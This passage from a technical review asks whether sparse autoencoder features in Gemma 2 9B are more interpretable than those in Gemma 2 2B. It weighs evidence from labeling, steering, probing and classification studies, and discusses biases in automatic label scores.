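These thresholds cover only noise in the test, not chance differences between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each and tested which measures could distinguish them. Apart from the reconstruction measures, only RAVEL disentanglement and the larger probing test (with one or five features) detected a real difference, and it was too small to separate the variants clearly. For the label score, differences between seeds and between moments in training were much larger than differences between variants. A study of model size should therefore train several SAEs per model or use the repeat runs in Gemma Scope 2.

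Chanin also used artificial data with known features to check whether SAEs that scored higher were really better. Label scores, the most popular test of whether a feature has one meaning, can't be checked this way because artificial features have no meaning that anyone could describe in words. This makes label scores one of the hardest tests to validate.

Dictionary width seems to affect probing very little. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, trained SAEs of different widths on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran the larger probing test. Widening the dictionary 32-fold, from about 16,000 to 524,000 features, raised the one-feature accuracy of two standard types of SAE by about 0.6 percentage points. The training method mattered more. Their own method, which refines its estimate of the active features in several steps,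 beat the better of the two by 1.5 points at the largest width. If a comparison of model sizes used a different method for each model, a difference like this could easily look like an effect of size.

### Gemma 2 2B against 9B

Wang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained 30 SAEs on each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, covering five selection rules and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. Every SAE has 16,384 features and was trained on about 500 million tokens from the same text collection. According to the paper's setup, the SAEs were trained on layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, both halfway through. However, the layers may not match, because the identifiers of the 2B model's example features refer to layer 20, which would be about 80% of the way through that model.

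The researchers studied whether features with good labels are also good for steering, so they didn't test the effect of model size on label scores. Scores generally fell gradually as L0 rose. For SAEs with low L0, the researchers describe the scores as robust in the 2B model and solid in the 9B. These descriptions suggest no large difference between the sizes, but they are too vague to rule out a gain of one or two points.

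The example labels don't show a clear difference between the two models either, since both have specific labels and vague ones. The 2B model has one feature for fractional differential equations and another labelled "terms related to sports, programming, or specific keywords from various contexts", which sounds like several meanings. The 9B model has one for gravitational lensing and a vague one for pronouns and verbs "in various contexts". Two lists of ten features are also far too few to compare the models.

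If a feature has one meaning, strengthening it should push a model's answer towards that concept and nothing else. Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote an answer. A language model then rated from 0 to 2 how well the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. It averaged 0.133 in the 2B model and 0.142 in the 9B, so neither steers well. Selecting the features with the largest effect on the model's confidence in its next token raised the scores to 0.328 and 0.289, with the smaller model ahead. Model family made more difference than size. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.171 before this selection and 0.399 after it.

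Steering isn't a good substitute for the label test, though. Ranking the study's 90 SAEs by label score and by steering score gave a Kendall correlation of 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on which of two SAEs was better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Label scores did not predict how much an SAE would gain from better feature selection.

The best evidence for the larger model comes from the other SAEBench tests. Wang and colleagues report that the 9B model did best on RAVEL and on spurious correlation removal. The spurious correlation test trains a classifier on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men, and checks whether switching off a few gender features removes the bias. Chanin's audit greatly weakens this result. With the standard setting of ten features, the score fell during training for two of the four SAEs he tested, which would mean that training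 made them worse. RAVEL disentanglement held up well in the audit, so the 9B model's higher RAVEL score is a modest sign that its features control single attributes more cleanly.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found a clearer advantage for the larger model. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 near 100 to detect jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic text. The SAEs came from layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B, which closely match in relative depth. The 9B models had consistently higher average scores, with an F1 above 0.85.

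But this result is weak evidence about whether each feature has one meaning. The classifier could combine every feature in the dictionary, so it could do well even if each feature had several meanings. The researchers attribute the gain to richer representations in the larger model, and it is hard to tell whether the SAE contributes to it. They average their baseline for raw activations over all three models (2B, 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B), so we can't use it to check whether raw activations improved by the same amount from the 2B to the 9B model.

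The difference in SAE width is a smaller problem. Both model sizes have SAEs with 16,384 features, but the reported advantage isn't broken down by width, and the wider SAEs have about 65,000 features for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B. Gallifant and colleagues treat the wider pair as having the same expansion factor, but the factors are about 28 and 37.

Liu and Deng tested whether the tokens a feature promotes form a coherent group. Averaged over the layers, 24.0% of features passed in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B. Their method would produce similar rates even if features in one model were more coherent, because they set the cutoffs separately for each model. They took the layer about two thirds of the way up and set the cutoff for each of three measures at that layer's median, so half of the features there pass each measure. If every feature in the 9B model were twice as coherent,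 its cutoffs would rise too. To compare sizes, the researchers would need to apply the 2B model's cutoffs to the 9B.

| Study and test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Controls met | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, automatic labels | robust at low L0 | solid at low L0 | width, L0, training text; depth according to the setup | expansion factor, repeat training runs |
| Wang and colleagues, steering with all features | 0.133 | 0.142 | same | same |
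| Wang and colleagues, steering with selected features | 0.328 | 0.289 | same | same |
| Gallifant and colleagues, F1 using many features | lower than 9B | above 0.85 | L0, depth | one width for the reported result, a baseline for each model, a limit on the number of features |
| Liu and Deng, features with coherent output tokens | 24.0% | 25.6% | same family and test, all layers | one pass mark for both models |

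None of these comparisons meets all the controls, and all of them cover the same two models, which differ in size by a factor of about four. The comparisons that come closest suggest that features in the 9B model aren't noticeably easier to label or steer with than features in the 2B model, but may be somewhat better at controlling single attributes. Google trained both models by distillation, so these results may not apply to models trained independently.

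Gemma 3 would allow a better test, because Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs with the same widths and L0 targets at matching relative depths for all five sizes. McDougall and colleagues scored labels at four layers of the 1B model. Repeating that at the other four sizes with the same labeling model would give the missing comparison across sizes.

### Why a larger model's scores could be too low or too high

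The label test probably disadvantages abstract features because the labeling model is given only ten tokens on either side of each activation. That is enough to recognize a feature for chemical elements, but a feature for a character who is hiding something might depend on a conversation several paragraphs back. If larger models have more features of this kind, their label scores could fall even though each feature still has one meaning.

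The ability of the labeling model matters for the same reason. OpenAI's researchers found that stronger models wrote better explanations of neurons, but that GPT-4 still did worse than people. A fair comparison requires using one labeling model for all sizes, but that model will still make more mistakes on the features of a 27B model if they are harder to describe. To check for this, people could label a small sample of features from each size. If they find the large model's features as clear as the small model's but the automatic scores differ, the difference comes from the labeling model.

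Merged concepts could push the scores in the other direction. A dictionary of fixed width might give a larger model one feature for bridges and tunnels where a smaller model has two. The label "transport infrastructure" would fit the merged feature well, so the test would count it as having one meaning. Merging unrelated concepts, such as bridges and tax law, should lower the score because no short label fits both.

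How often this merging happens is unclear. For Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs and higher L0 had no significant effect on label scores. Wang and colleagues found that scores fall as L0 rises, which seems to conflict with this, but they tested L0 values up to about 820, while the Gemma Scope 2 targets for these SAEs stop at 150. At the same width, the 1B model's SAEs also have a much larger expansion factor than the 27B's, so merging could be rare in the smaller model and common in the larger one.

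How often the features fire could also tilt the comparison. McDougall and colleagues found that features that fire rarely are slightly easier to label. The average firing rate of a feature depends only on L0 and the dictionary width $M$:

$$\text{average firing rate} = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

Dictionaries with the same width and L0 also have the same average firing rate, whatever the size of the model. With 16,384 features and an L0 of 100, the average feature fires on about 0.6% of tokens. In *Qwen-Scope*, the 8B model's dictionary is twice as wide as the 1.7B model's, so at $k = 50$ the average feature fires on 0.08% of tokens in the 8B and 0.15% in the 1.7B. A label comparison between those two models would slightly favor the 8B even if model size had no effect on meaning.
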